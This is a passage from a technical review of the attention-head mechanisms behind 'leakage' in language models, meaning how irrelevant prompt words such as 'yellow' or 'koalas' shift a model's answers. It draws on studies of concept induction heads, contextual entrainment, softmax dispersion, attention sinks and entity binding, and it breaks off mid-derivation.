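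Some attention heads' matrices contain associations of their own. The researchers applied these matrices to the plain input vectors and found that a head's matrix still linked the subject to the answer in 30% of the cases in which an attention layer produced the answer in GPT-2, and in 39% of such cases in GPT-J. Models without MLP layers can also contain associations. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues examined one-layer models that had only attention heads, in which "Israel" earlier in the text made "nes" more likely after "K", as in "Knesset", Israel's parliament.

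Words differ in how strongly they affect other positions. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each of 800 words shifted a model's answers to 150 questions, such as whether the word was male or female. Words with specific meanings, such as the names of famous people, generally caused larger shifts. Their vectors also lined up better with the directions that the attention heads' matrices transmit most strongly. If the same holds for leakage, "koalas" should leak more than "animals". The measured effect also depended on the receiving word, with a male name changing the vector of a following "he" more than that of a following "she".

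### Heads that copy meaning

Leakage from Hebrew to English requires the model to move something other than the exact token. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found attention heads that do this, which they call concept induction heads. These heads copy the meaning of a word, while token induction heads copy text one token at a time.

To find attention heads that copy whole words, the researchers used words that the models split into several tokens, such as "waxwing" ("w", "ax", "wing"). They took each head's output from a prompt in which the model was about to repeat the word and inserted it into a prompt in which the word had not appeared. Then they measured whether the probability of "ax" rose one step later, after "w". A head that raised it had probably copied the whole word, because a head that copies single tokens would raise only "w". These heads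 tended to read from the last token of a word, where Geva and colleagues also found the enriched vector. They overlapped little with the heads that copied random tokens.

Feucht and colleagues then gave the models a list of ten words, followed by the start of a matching list of translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. They disabled the highest-ranked heads of one type by replacing their outputs with averages over ordinary text. The results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters were:

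| Heads disabled | Translations, synonyms, antonyms | Exact copies of English words | Exact copies of nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction heads | Accuracy falls | Little change | Little change |
| Token induction heads | Little change | Little change | Accuracy collapses |

The model still copied English words in both cases because either kind of head can copy them. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 behaved similarly, but disabling token induction heads had less clear effects in Pythia. The two kinds of head were also harder to distinguish when every word was a single token, as "yellow" usually is.

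With 32 of its token induction heads disabled, Llama 2 paraphrased sentences it was supposed to repeat, such as by replacing "in many cases" with "many times". Llama 3 rewrote a Python loop as a list comprehension. In both examples, the model kept the meaning but changed the wording.

An experiment with four languages is more relevant to leakage. The researchers took the outputs of 80 concept induction heads from a prompt that asked Llama 2 to translate the Spanish word for "child" into Italian. When they inserted these outputs into a prompt that asked the model to translate a different word from Japanese into Chinese, it wrote the Chinese word for "child". The heads carried the meaning, and other parts of the model determined the language. Similar heads could carry the meaning of the Hebrew word for koalas into an English answer.

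That content still has to make "eucalyptus" more likely, not just "koala". The association could come from enrichment at the Hebrew word or from an MLP layer that responds to the koala content once it arrives. The tasks also required the models to use the listed words, whereas leakage prompts don't require the concept word. Disabling these heads while a model answers leakage prompts would show whether they matter there. If they do, the lift of "eucalyptus" should fall even though the model can still repeat "koalas" exactly.

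### A conceptual subspace in Llama 3.1

A model can also name something that the prompt only describes. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a series of descriptions paired with words, followed by a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite" (moon). With 24 example pairs, the model gave the right word 88% of the time.

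The researchers compared the vectors at the last position for many such concepts. From about halfway through the model's 80 layers, the vectors differed mainly along a shared set of directions, which they call a conceptual subspace. The relations between concepts within this subspace stayed nearly the same through the later layers. To test whether the model uses it, they changed only the part of the vector that lay in the subspace, or only the part outside it:

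| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Use the wrong description of the target, then restore the part in the subspace | Restores up to 98% of the lost log-probability |
| Use wrong descriptions in the examples, then restore the part in the subspace | Restores up to 91% |
| Use wrong words in the examples, then restore the part in the subspace | Restores up to 88% |
| Remove the part in the subspace | Lowers the right word's log-probability by more than 1 at the most sensitive layers |
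| Remove everything outside the subspace | Hardly reduces performance, except in the final layers |

Restoring the subspace worked best around layers 40 to 42. A drop of 1 in log-probability leaves a word with about 37% of its former probability, so removing the subspace made the right answer much less likely but did not eliminate it. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has other ways to reach the word. They also measured the difference between two concepts' vectors on one set of examples, then added it to the second concept's vector on another set. This shifted the answer towards the first concept.

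Random subspaces of the same size had much smaller effects, but they are a fairly weak baseline. The method selects directions along which the concepts vary a lot, so the same number of random directions will capture much less of that variation.

The study shows that a large model can assemble the meaning of an absent word in its middle layers and put it into words later. The attention heads that matter for this, mostly in layers 17 to 40, read from the examples. If heads also brought in content from an irrelevant word such as "koalas", later layers might treat it as part of the concept to be named. The study did not test this, because all the descriptions and examples were relevant to the task. The effects were weaker in smaller models, but even a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters leaks, so leakage probably doesn't depend on such a well-organised subspace.

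### Associations that appear in the wrong context

An association can be useful in one context and spurious in another, and the structure of an attention head makes the two hard to separate. Because a head chooses where to read separately from what it writes, its direct contribution to a logit is a product. For a source word $s$, a current word $t$ and a possible next word $w$:

$$\text{score}(s,t,w) = a(s,t) \times c(s,w)$$

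The attention weight $a$ depends on the source word and the current word, and the content $c$ depends on the source word and the next word. Neither depends on all three words. This is why the head that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues describe can't learn "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" without the wrong combinations. Suppose that the content from "keep" adds 4 to "mind" and 3 to "bay" per unit of attention (these figures are invented):

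| Current word | Attention to "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in" | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| "at" | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

After "at", this head gives "mind" a higher score than "bay". To prevent "keep … in bay", the head would have to either stop reading from "keep" after "in", which would also lose "keep … in mind", or stop raising the score of "bay", which would lose "keep … at bay". No choice of weights gives both correct phrases a positive score and both wrong ones zero.

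The rest of the model can correct the error. The direct term for "at" could lower "mind" by 1.6, but it would do so after every "at", whether or not "keep" came earlier. Two heads could each handle one phrase, but this would use up a second head. In models with MLP layers, a neuron could also respond to the combination of "keep" and "at".

The same constraint applies to "yellow", even in a deep model. The prompts "He likes yellow. He works as a" and "He likes yellow. His favorite fruit is the" are identical up to "yellow", so any given head has the same content to move from there in both, and only its attention weight can differ. If the head raises "school" half as much as "banana" in the fruit prompt, it also does so in the job prompt. The slot prior then makes "banana" a likely fruit and "school" the start of a likely job. The model could keep "yellow" from promoting "school" in the job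 prompt by attending less to "yellow" there or by cancelling the content in later layers.

Chughtai and colleagues observed this kind of error in Pythia 2.8B. When the prompt asked about Michael Jordan's country, one attention head raised the score for "basketball" but for no other sport. The sports heads they examined extracted no sport for Stephen Hawking, so their output depended on something in the subject's vector. In some heads, the question affected the result indirectly, through the attention weights.

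The stray push towards "basketball" rarely does much harm, because several other mechanisms support the right country. The prompt "He works as a" has no right answer for them to support, so a similar push from "yellow" may be enough to determine which job the model gives the man.

### Telling stored associations from overlap

Gonen and colleagues write that leakage reflects associations the model has learned, but that would be true whether the model stores them in its MLP layers or in overlapping vectors. Replacing MLP outputs would separate the two explanations. One would run the prompt with "yellow" but replace the MLP outputs at that position with those from a neutral word, such as "mornings". The attention patterns would have to stay fixed, since the change could also affect how much the heads read from that position. If the association is in those MLP layers, most of the lift should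 vanish. Combining this with the earlier test, which removes the overlap between the output vectors of "yellow" and "school", gives these predictions:

| Where the link is | Lift after replacing the MLP outputs at "yellow" | Lift after removing the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layers at "yellow" | Mostly disappears | Mostly remains |
| Overlap between output vectors | Mostly remains | Mostly disappears |
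| Matrix of an attention head | Mostly remains | Mostly remains |
| MLP layers at the last position | Mostly remains | Mostly remains |

If the lift persists after both changes, replacing the MLP outputs at the last position would help distinguish the two remaining possibilities. In a Qwen model, replacing the early attention outputs at "yellow" would also be worthwhile.

Nobody seems to have published this test for a leakage prompt. Kukreja and colleagues came closest. They found that MLP layers enrich irrelevant words too, but they did not isolate how that enrichment affects the answer. Deleting whole MLP outputs at the subject of a question reduced support for the right answer even when the prompt contained no irrelevant text, so the deletion also removed useful computation. They also could not establish that attention heads carry the added associations intact to the last position.

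Replacing all the MLP outputs at "yellow" would have a similar drawback, because those outputs may also help the model recognise the word as a colour. A narrower test would change only the neurons whose vectors $v_i$ most strongly favour "school" after passing through the relevant head's matrix. If this removed the lift for "school" but not for "banana", the result would point to a specific stored association rather than general damage to the model's representation of "yellow".

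## Attention heads that copy from the prompt

An attention head can raise a word's logit by copying the word from the prompt, without drawing on any association. In "He likes yellow. He works as a", such a head would read from "yellow" and raise the logit of "yellow" itself. The result is contextual entrainment, a rise in a token's logit because it appeared earlier in the prompt. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *Llama See, Llama Do* and found the effect in all five models they tested.

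Unlike copying, leakage raises the probability of associated words that are not in the prompt, such as "school". A model could show either effect without the other, so evidence for one doesn't establish the other. They may still be connected, because a copied word could make related words more likely.

### Copying with and without a cue

Language models also copy through induction, which needs a repeated cue. If A was followed by B earlier in a text, the model predicts B when A appears again. For example, if a text contains the random sequence "Category 40 ids node struction" and later "Category 40 ids node", the model predicts "struction".

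In small models, two attention heads in different layers produce this copying. The first adds information about the preceding token to every position. If the prompt contains "node" followed by "struction", the vector at "struction" then includes the information that "node" came before it. The second head's query matches this information only when "node" appears again, and the head then reads from "struction" and raises its logit.

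Entrainment does not require such a cue. When Niu and colleagues put the word "Promotion" before "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", the logit of "Promotion" rose, although nothing in the question resembles it.

The same attention head can copy a word from the prompt with or without an earlier cue. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja and colleagues call copying without a cue "parroting". They removed the earlier cue from controlled prompts but kept the word to be copied, its position and the end of the prompt the same. The heads they had selected copied less, but did not stop. In another test, they froze the attention patterns and replaced the content at one position with that of a different word. The heads' outputs shifted towards the new word, so the effect depends on the content at the positions the heads attend to as well as on the attention patterns.

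Induction and entrainment are thus two different behaviours that may share attention heads. They are easy to confuse in experiments because, when a prompt repeats part of its own wording, either one could explain why an earlier word becomes more likely.

Another type of head responds when a word recurs. Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, found three in the first two layers of GPT-2 Small, none of them among the model's 16 induction heads. When "doctor" appears a second time in a sentence, these heads read strongly from the first occurrence. One of them also read from "doctor" at the synonym "physician", 29% as strongly. These heads can't explain entrainment alone, because they act only once the word has appeared again.

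### How much an earlier word gains

Niu and colleagues built their prompts from a dataset of simple facts, such as capitals, currencies and the colours of fruit. They placed one of four kinds of context before a question and measured the logit of a word from that context. The table gives an example of each kind, with average logits for Llama-3.1-8B over all the types of fact:

| Context | Example | Word measured | Logit without context | Logit with context |
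|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | "On the inside, bananas are white." | "white" | 8.9 | 13.0 |
| Irrelevant | "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | "Ottawa" | 3.1 | 8.0 |
| Random | "Promotion" | "Promotion" | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| False | "On the inside, bananas are green." | "green" | – | Rises more than after a true statement |

The random word is the clearest evidence for entrainment. The banana example also partly cues induction, because "are" comes before "white" and ends the question about mangoes.

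Niu and colleagues report that a word's probability could rise by a factor of 10 to 100 if it had appeared earlier in the prompt. For random words, the average probability rose from 0.034% to 0.35% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.0035% to 0.36% in its instruction-tuned version. The words were still very unlikely after these increases, so copying will seldom determine the answer by itself when the model has a strong candidate.

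The logits rose by similar amounts in the two versions of the model. For the first three kinds of context, they rose by 4.1, 4.9 and 4.0 in the base model and by 3.4, 4.6 and 4.3 in the tuned one. Stronger copying is therefore probably not why instruction-tuned Llama models leak more than their base models.

False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. Before a question about where Greece is, "Japan is in Africa" raised the model's score for "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised its score for "Asia". A head that copied every word with the same strength would not produce this difference, so meaning must affect the copying, though the study does not establish how.

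Context can also help a model answer correctly. With no context, Llama-3.1-8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football". After a sentence about Russia's primary language, its top answers included "Spanish". On average, related facts raised the correct answer's logit by 0.75 in this model, while irrelevant sentences and random words lowered it by about 1.2.

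### Finding the heads with an on-off mask

To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues looked for a small set whose removal would stop the copying. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so there are far too many combinations to try. Testing one head at a time could miss heads that substitute for one another. They therefore trained a mask, a set of on-off switches, for all heads at once:

1. Each head $h$ gets a switch that multiplies its head write by 1 (on) or 0 (off).
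2. Each switch has an adjustable number $l_h$. In every training step, the program adds random noise to this number and turns the head on if the result is positive. The head is then on with probability $p_h = 1/(1+e^{-l_h})$.
3. The program runs the model on prompts with a distracting fact and calculates how well the current switches work.
4. It adjusts the numbers by gradient descent, which needs to know how a small change in each number would affect the result. A switch that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful slope, so the program substitutes a smooth curve for the jump when it calculates the adjustment.
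5. It repeats this for up to 500 passes through the training data. The model's own weights never change.

In simplified notation, the quantity to minimise is

$$\text{loss} = z_{\text{distracting}} - z_{\text{correct}} + \frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_h (1-p_h)$$

where $H$ is the number of heads. The first two terms reward switches that lower the distracting word relative to the correct one. The last term penalises turning heads off, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A head therefore stays off only if removing it helps enough.

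For capitals, the method turned off 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total. On prompts held back from training, this removed nearly all of the entrainment:

| | Logit of the distracting capital, without and with the distracting fact | Mean rank, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.75 → 12.99 | 1,757 → 38 |
| 36 heads off | 7.87 → 8.01 | 1,707 → 1,290 |

The increase in the logit shrank from 4.24 to 0.14. But the correct capital had an average rank of 1.00 in all four conditions, so even the original model almost always ranked it first.

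For other types of fact, the method turned off 30 to 110 heads. Turning off the 36 heads for capitals had little effect on other abilities. Accuracy in correcting misspelt words and translating from English into French fell by 0.2 to 3 percentage points, and the model still solved all the addition problems. An answer counted as correct if it was among the top three.

The method finds one set of heads that works, but other sets work too. When Niu and colleagues ran the search for capitals five more times, each run turned off between 60 and 96 heads. Any two of these runs shared 32–55% of the heads that either one found. Random sets of these sizes would share only 3–5%, so the search is not arbitrary, but the heads appear to be partly interchangeable. The dataset also has only 24 facts about capitals, which is a narrow basis for identifying particular heads.

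### Specific to one relation or shared

Niu and colleagues conclude that the heads are specific to a relation (a type of fact) because searches for different relations found different sets of heads. This is weak evidence, since repeated searches for the same relation also found different sets. Turning off the heads found for one relation and testing the model on the other relations is more informative.

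They did this with the 36 heads for capitals. In all 14 other relations, the correct word's lead over the distracting one grew. The gain ranged from 24% of what the relation's own heads achieved (for tools and their tasks) to 98% (for the largest city in a country). This suggests that the relations share heads to a good extent, and the percentages may understate the sharing because some relations' own sets had two or three times as many heads.

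Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, looked for shared heads directly. They studied whole sentences in 26 models from seven families. For example, they put "Paris is part of France." before "Which country is Tokyo in?" and measured how likely the model was to answer with the sentence about Paris. Their measure is the average change in log-probability per token:

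$$\text{entrainment} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log P(c_i \mid c, q, c_{<i}) - \log P(c_i \mid q, c_{<i})\Big]$$

Here $c$ is the sentence, $n$ is its number of tokens, $q$ is the question, and $c_{<i}$ is the part of the sentence before token $i$ in the answer.

In six of the models, they trained a separate mask for each of 16 relations. Their loss also penalised changes to the model's normal predictions, and it put little further pressure on the mask once the model preferred its usual answer to the copied sentence. They called a head shared if at least 8 of the 16 masks turned it off. These heads made up 2–4% of the total. The averages over the six models were:

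| Heads turned off | Entrainment | Change in accuracy without context (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | – |
| Random heads, as many as the shared ones | 2.01 | −4.1 |
| Shared heads | 1.11 | −2.3 |
| The relation's own heads | 0.05 | −6.8 |

An entrainment of 2.02 means that the probability of each token in the repeated sentence rose about 7.5 times. Turning off the shared heads removed nearly half of this effect, and applying a relation's own mask removed almost all of it. These single-relation masks also damaged ordinary answers more, so they probably included some heads that help recall the facts.

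*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) compared 19 relations in Llama-3.1-8B. Zheng and Shi searched for 80 heads for each relation and another 80 for all relations combined. Their prompts placed a true fact before an unfinished one, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They then measured how much of the correct answer's lost lead each set of heads restored.

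The mixed set restored 146% on average, and a relation's own set restored 140%. Values above 100% mean that the correct answer led by more than it did without the distracting fact. Heads that the single-relation searches rarely found restored only 8%.

On average, a single-relation set shared 33 heads with the mixed set of 80, compared with about 6 expected by chance. This is more convincing evidence for a shared core than the fact that 75 of the 80 heads also appeared in at least one single-relation set, because 19 random sets of 80 heads would be expected to include about 63 of them.

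A set of heads found for one relation worked clearly best on that relation. Different heads could also have much the same effect. When Zheng and Shi searched within a family of similar relations and excluded the mixed set, the next 80 heads still restored 96%.

Most plausibly, many heads can copy, some of them do so for most relations, and the relation affects how much each contributes. Induction may partly explain why the same heads copy for different relations, since a mechanism that completes any repeated pattern would work across relations. In Zheng and Shi's example, "is" comes before "Tokyo" and also ends the prompt, which is a cue for induction. In Liu and Chu's measure, the model predicts each word of the repeated sentence after seeing the words before it, so every word after the first has such a cue.

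The prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a" does not repeat "likes", so it has no such cue for "yellow". The shared heads are reasonable to test on leakage prompts, but those that depend on a cue should contribute little.

### How copying changes with model size

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured entrainment in seven Cerebras-GPT models, with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and six Pythia models, with 410 million to 12 billion. They used the same four kinds of context as Niu and colleagues and fitted a power law to the rise in the distracting word's logit:

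$$E(N) = a\,N^b$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, and the sign of $b$ determines whether entrainment grows or shrinks as models get larger.

| Context | Cerebras-GPT, 111 million | Cerebras-GPT, 13 billion | $b$, Cerebras-GPT | $b$, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 9.69 | 2.30 | −0.330 | −0.258 |
| Related | 7.06 | 3.90 | −0.135 | −0.089 |
| Irrelevant | 3.02 | 4.61 | +0.091 | +0.078 |
| Random | 0.82 | 1.97 | +0.217 | +0.156 |

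In the fit for Cerebras-GPT, a model with ten times as many parameters has about 1.6 times as much entrainment to random words and about half as much to false statements. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at copying patterns but also better at filtering out claims that conflict with what they have learned. Random words make no claims, so this filtering does not affect them.

Niu and colleagues found a similar pattern in two Llama 2 models. For related facts, the distracting word's logit rose less in the 13-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion-parameter model (3.6 versus 4.1). It rose more for irrelevant facts (3.8 versus 3.1) and random words (3.9 versus 1.9).

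The drop for false statements is harder to interpret than the other trends. In the examples Kukreja and colleagues give for the scaling study, the false statement repeats the question's subject and wording, as when "The capital of Germany is Munich" comes before "The capital of Germany is". This repetition is a perfect cue for induction. Niu and colleagues instead used false statements about a different subject from the question's. The drop may therefore reflect how larger models treat a completed pattern that contradicts a known fact, rather than entrainment itself.

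About a third of the drop also comes from a higher baseline. Without any context, the logit of the false answer was 3.65 in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model and 6.19 in the largest, perhaps because larger models have learned that Munich is at least a German city. This left less room for the context to raise the logit.

The trend for random words looks more reliable. The random word's logit rose relative to the correct answer's by 0.73 in the smallest model and 2.18 in the largest, which multiplies its odds against the correct answer by about 2 and 9. But most of the growth with model size had occurred by 2.7 billion parameters. Between 2.7 billion and 13 billion, the increase in the word's own logit grew only from 1.76 to 1.97, so extending the power law to much larger models would be risky.

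Liu and Chu's results seem to differ, since entrainment generally fell with model size in their experiments. For opinion statements in the Qwen3 models, it fell from 3.91 at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 at 32 billion. It also fell for true statements of fact but rose slightly for false ones, whereas entrainment for false statements fell in the Cerebras-GPT and Pythia models.

Much of this conflict comes from comparing different kinds of context. Liu and Chu's true facts belong to the same relation as the question, so they correspond to the "related" context, for which both studies found a decline. Liu and Chu did not test random words or facts from a different relation, so their results do not contradict the increase that the other study found with those contexts.

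For false statements, the difference may come from the measure. A log-probability, unlike a logit, cannot rise above zero, so a sentence that is already easy to predict can gain little from appearing in the prompt. Suppose every model repeats a sentence from the prompt with an average log-probability of −0.5 per token (all figures here are invented). If a small model gives a true sentence −4.4 without the context and a large model gives it −3.9, the gains are 3.9 and 3.4. The large model's gain is smaller only because its log-probability without the context was higher. A model that has learned the facts may give a false sentence a lower log-probability without the context, so the gain for false sentences could rise with model size. This explanation fits the direction of Liu and Chu's trends, but confirming it would require the log-probabilities with and without context.

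The "irrelevant" row is the closest match for "He likes yellow", a realistic sentence that is irrelevant to the man's job. That row suggests that any contribution of copying to leakage should grow slowly with model size. The studies of leakage found no consistent trend with size, which may mean that copying contributes little or that other changes offset its growth.

Another of Liu and Chu's results is closer to leakage. Putting an opinion in the prompt made the opposite opinion on the same issue more likely as an answer to an unrelated question, even though the opposite opinion was not in the prompt. The gain was 0.4–0.6 per token in the smallest models and 0.8–1.0 in the largest. Liu and Chu attribute this to larger models picking up more of the topic and style. But two opinions on the same issue probably share many words, so ordinary copying could explain some of the gain.

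### What copying could add to leakage

Copying could contribute to leakage by bringing the concept word to the position where the model answers. Related words would then gain too, because their output vectors overlap with the concept word's. An irrelevant sentence raised the measured word by 4.9 on average in Llama-3.1-8B. If "yellow" gained that much from a pure copy, "school" would gain about 2.0 with the invented cosine of 0.4 used earlier, but only 0.5 with a cosine of 0.1. A gain of 2.0 could easily change which job the model names, while a gain of 0.5 would matter only if the leading jobs were nearly tied.

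The word "yellow" is so unlikely after "He works as a" that the output would show no sign of copying, even if copying had caused the leak.

Heads may also copy a word's associations along with the word itself. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja and colleagues compared head writes with pure copies of the same strength. The heads' writes favoured words associated with the source word more than the pure copies did, so overlap between output vectors cannot explain all of the extra support for those words. When a sentence contains several content words, such as "Springs compress under load", some heads write a mixture of them, weighted by attention. A concept word in a long sentence may therefore contribute less than "yellow" does in "He likes yellow".

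One example from Niu and colleagues comes close to showing leakage through such heads. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the false statement "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" and then asked for the capital of Nigeria. "Moscow" became the fourth most likely token, but "Berlin", which was not in the prompt, was second. The logit for "Berlin" was 0.86 below that of the first token of "Abuja", and the logit for "Moscow" was 2.00 below it. After the researchers turned off the 36 heads for capitals, "Berlin" fell to 53rd place and "Moscow" to 68th.

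The heads therefore affected an associated word as well as a copied one. "Berlin" may have come from "Germany" through a stored fact, or from overlap with the vectors of "Germany" and "Moscow". It is a less surprising leak than a school bus, because the prompt mentions Germany and asks for a capital. The result also comes from a single prompt, and the search had selected these heads because they promoted the wrong capitals.

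Turning off entrainment heads could also help test whether copying "yellow" causes the leak to "school". If this removed the lift of "yellow" but left that of "school" unchanged, copying would not be the source of the leak. If both fell, copying would be a plausible cause but not the only one, because setting a head's output to zero also removes any associations it writes. Separating the two would require removing only the part of the heads' output that points along the output vector of "yellow" and measuring how much the lift of "school" falls.

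Copying is also unlikely to explain every effect of irrelevant words on an answer. Kukreja and colleagues identified "intrusion heads", whose attention to irrelevant text is associated with weaker support for the correct answer. None of the 20 highest-scoring intrusion heads were among the entrainment heads. Copying single tokens cannot explain leakage from Hebrew to English either.

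## Attention spread over irrelevant words

A word can affect the next token only if some attention head attends to it, and softmax makes every head attend at least slightly to an irrelevant word such as "yellow". Each attention weight is proportional to the exponential of a position's score, which is the scaled dot product of the query and that position's key. Because an exponential is never zero, every position the head can attend to gets some weight (rounding aside), however poorly its key matches the query.

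The size of that weight depends on the gaps between scores and on the number of positions. Suppose that one relevant token scores 5 above all the others, which are tied. Among $n$ tokens, its weight is $e^5/(e^5+n-1)$:

| Tokens | Weight on the relevant token | Weight on each other token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 60% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 0.09% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 0.01% |

The relevant token loses most of its weight as the text grows, although its score is still 5 higher than any irrelevant token's. A longer text increases the total weight on irrelevant tokens but reduces the weight on each one, such as "yellow".

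### Dispersion in long texts

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that this loss of focus is unavoidable in standard transformers. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most $\delta$, every weight lies between two limits that shrink as the text grows:

$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{-\delta} \;\leq\; a_j \;\leq\; \frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta}$$

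A model with a finite vocabulary and continuous layers can only produce attention scores within a fixed range, however long the text is. Every attention weight therefore approaches zero as the number of tokens grows.

How soon this matters depends on $\delta$. When the researchers gave two Gemma models a code file of about 4,000 tokens, $\delta$ averaged 5.7 across the smaller model's heads and 5.8 across the larger model's. At that length, a head with an average $\delta$ could give any one token at most 7–8% of its attention. Some heads were far more selective, with $\delta$ as high as 32.7 in the larger model.

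Veličković and colleagues trained a network with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Lowering the softmax temperature whenever the attention weights were too spread out raised the last two figures only to 57.7% and 14.0%. They call this fix ad hoc and recommend more research on alternatives to softmax.

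*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) proposed a fix that depends on length. It multiplies the scores by $s \ln n$, where each head learns its own $s$. A lead of $L$ then becomes $sL\ln n$, and the weight on the leading token is

$$\frac{n^{sL}}{n^{sL}+n-1}$$

If $sL$ is greater than 1, this weight approaches 100% as the text grows. In *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025), the method improved retrieval of a passkey from a long text with almost every position encoding tested. In *Learning to Focus* (2025), transformers trained with a lower or learned softmax temperature also did better on long texts. The best amount of sharpening probably differs between heads, since *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) showed that it depends on how many other words score close to the top.

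All of these methods shift a head's attention toward the words it already scores highest. They would reduce leakage if "yellow" had a low score, but increase it if "yellow" had the highest score.

### Why length explains little of the leakage

Most leakage prompts are about ten words long. "He likes yellow. He works as a" has eight tokens, or nine with the start marker that many models add. Gonen and colleagues added "Complete the sentence:" for the GPT models, and chat formatting adds some tokens, but the prompts are still far shorter than those at which dispersion becomes severe.

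In such a short prompt, a selective head gives almost no weight to "yellow". In the invented head, content from "yellow" adds 4.0 to the logit of "school" per unit of weight. If "yellow" gets the leftover 0.6% from the table above, the logit rises by only 0.025. Raising it by 1.2 would take a weight of 0.3. If the other eight positions have equal scores, "yellow" would have to score about 1.2 higher than they do to get that weight. Its key would then have to match the query better than the other keys do, and softmax's inability to give zero weight doesn't explain why it would.

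A head could also be unselective. If it gives all nine positions the same score, "yellow" gets 11% of the weight and the lift is 0.44. Small contributions from many heads could also add up. Suppose that 200 heads each give "yellow" 0.6% of their attention and move content that changes the logit by 1 per unit of weight. If they all push towards "school", the total is about 1.3. If each is equally likely to push towards or away from it, the total will typically be only about 0.1 in either direction. Such small contributions can therefore matter only if the heads tend to push in the same direction.

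Kukreja and colleagues found evidence against a simple effect of length. They placed 1 to 300 tokens of irrelevant text in front of factual questions. The drop in the right answer's logit and the attention that the most affected heads paid to the irrelevant text both levelled off at about 50 tokens. If dispersion were the main cause, both should have kept growing as the text got longer.

### Attention parked on the first token

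The logit formula multiplies the attention weight on "yellow" by the effect of that word's content on the logit of "school". If that effect is zero, attention to "yellow" does not directly change the logit, even at a weight of 1. A map of attention weights cannot show whether that effect is zero.

The clearest example is the attention sink, a position that receives a lot of attention although it contributes little. It is usually the first token, often a special marker for the start of the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that this marker receives almost 80% of all attention in a typical prompt in the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Heads that gave the first token more than 80% of their attention on average made up 46% of all heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion one and 78% in the 405-billion one.

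A head's attention weights must sum to one, so it always attends to something, but it can have almost no effect by attending to a position with a small value vector. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends strongly to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the start marker otherwise. Of the positions they compared, the start marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest, so the head does almost nothing until an apostrophe appears.

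The first token is a natural attention sink because every later position can read from it, while its vector contains nothing from the rest of the text, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's keys are short but point in nearly the same direction as the queries, which is enough to give it a high attention score. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work arguing that sinks in models that process images also carry global information that affects the output. But in a decoder-only model the first token comes before "yellow", so a head that reads from it cannot pick up anything about the colour there.

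Sinks should therefore limit leakage. Barbero and colleagues tested something similar by changing one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measuring how much the vectors at other positions changed. The change spread much further when they removed the start marker, but part of that difference may come from damage to the model. In small models they trained with the marker always at the start, removing it raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56, so removing the marker is a poor way to learn how a model would behave with a weaker sink.

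The studies of leakage found no consistent decline with model size. If attention spread were the main cause, larger Llama models should leak less, because more of their heads put most of their attention on the first token. The finding is weak evidence against this explanation, since the remaining heads could be the ones that produce the leakage.

### Keeping attributes with their owners

A model that reads "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is" has to keep track of whose taste is whose. Researchers call this binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied it with prompts that name only a country for each person: Alice's home is the French capital and Bob's is the Thai one. The model then has to name Bob's city. They found that the model adds a kind of tag to the vectors of each person and the matching country. For an attribute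 $c$ that belongs to owner number $k$, the vector is approximately

$$x = f(c) + b_k$$

where $f(c)$ represents the attribute itself and $b_k$ is the tag. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches his.

Using 500 examples, researchers estimated the difference between the first and second tags that a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model uses to link people to countries. They then used this difference to swap the two countries' tags. Accuracy on the original facts fell from 99–100% to 0–3%, because the model placed Alice in Thailand's capital and Bob in France's. Swapping the people's tags had the same effect, and swapping both restored accuracy to 97–99%. Using random vectors of the same length instead changed almost nothing. When the researchers made two tags very similar, accuracy fell to about 50%, so the model could no longer tell which person went with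 which country.

This structure suggests how Henry's koalas could reach Michael's food even if the tags are correct. A head that reads from "koalas" with weight $a$ writes

$$a\,xW = a\,f(\text{koalas})\,W + a\,b_{\text{Henry}}W$$

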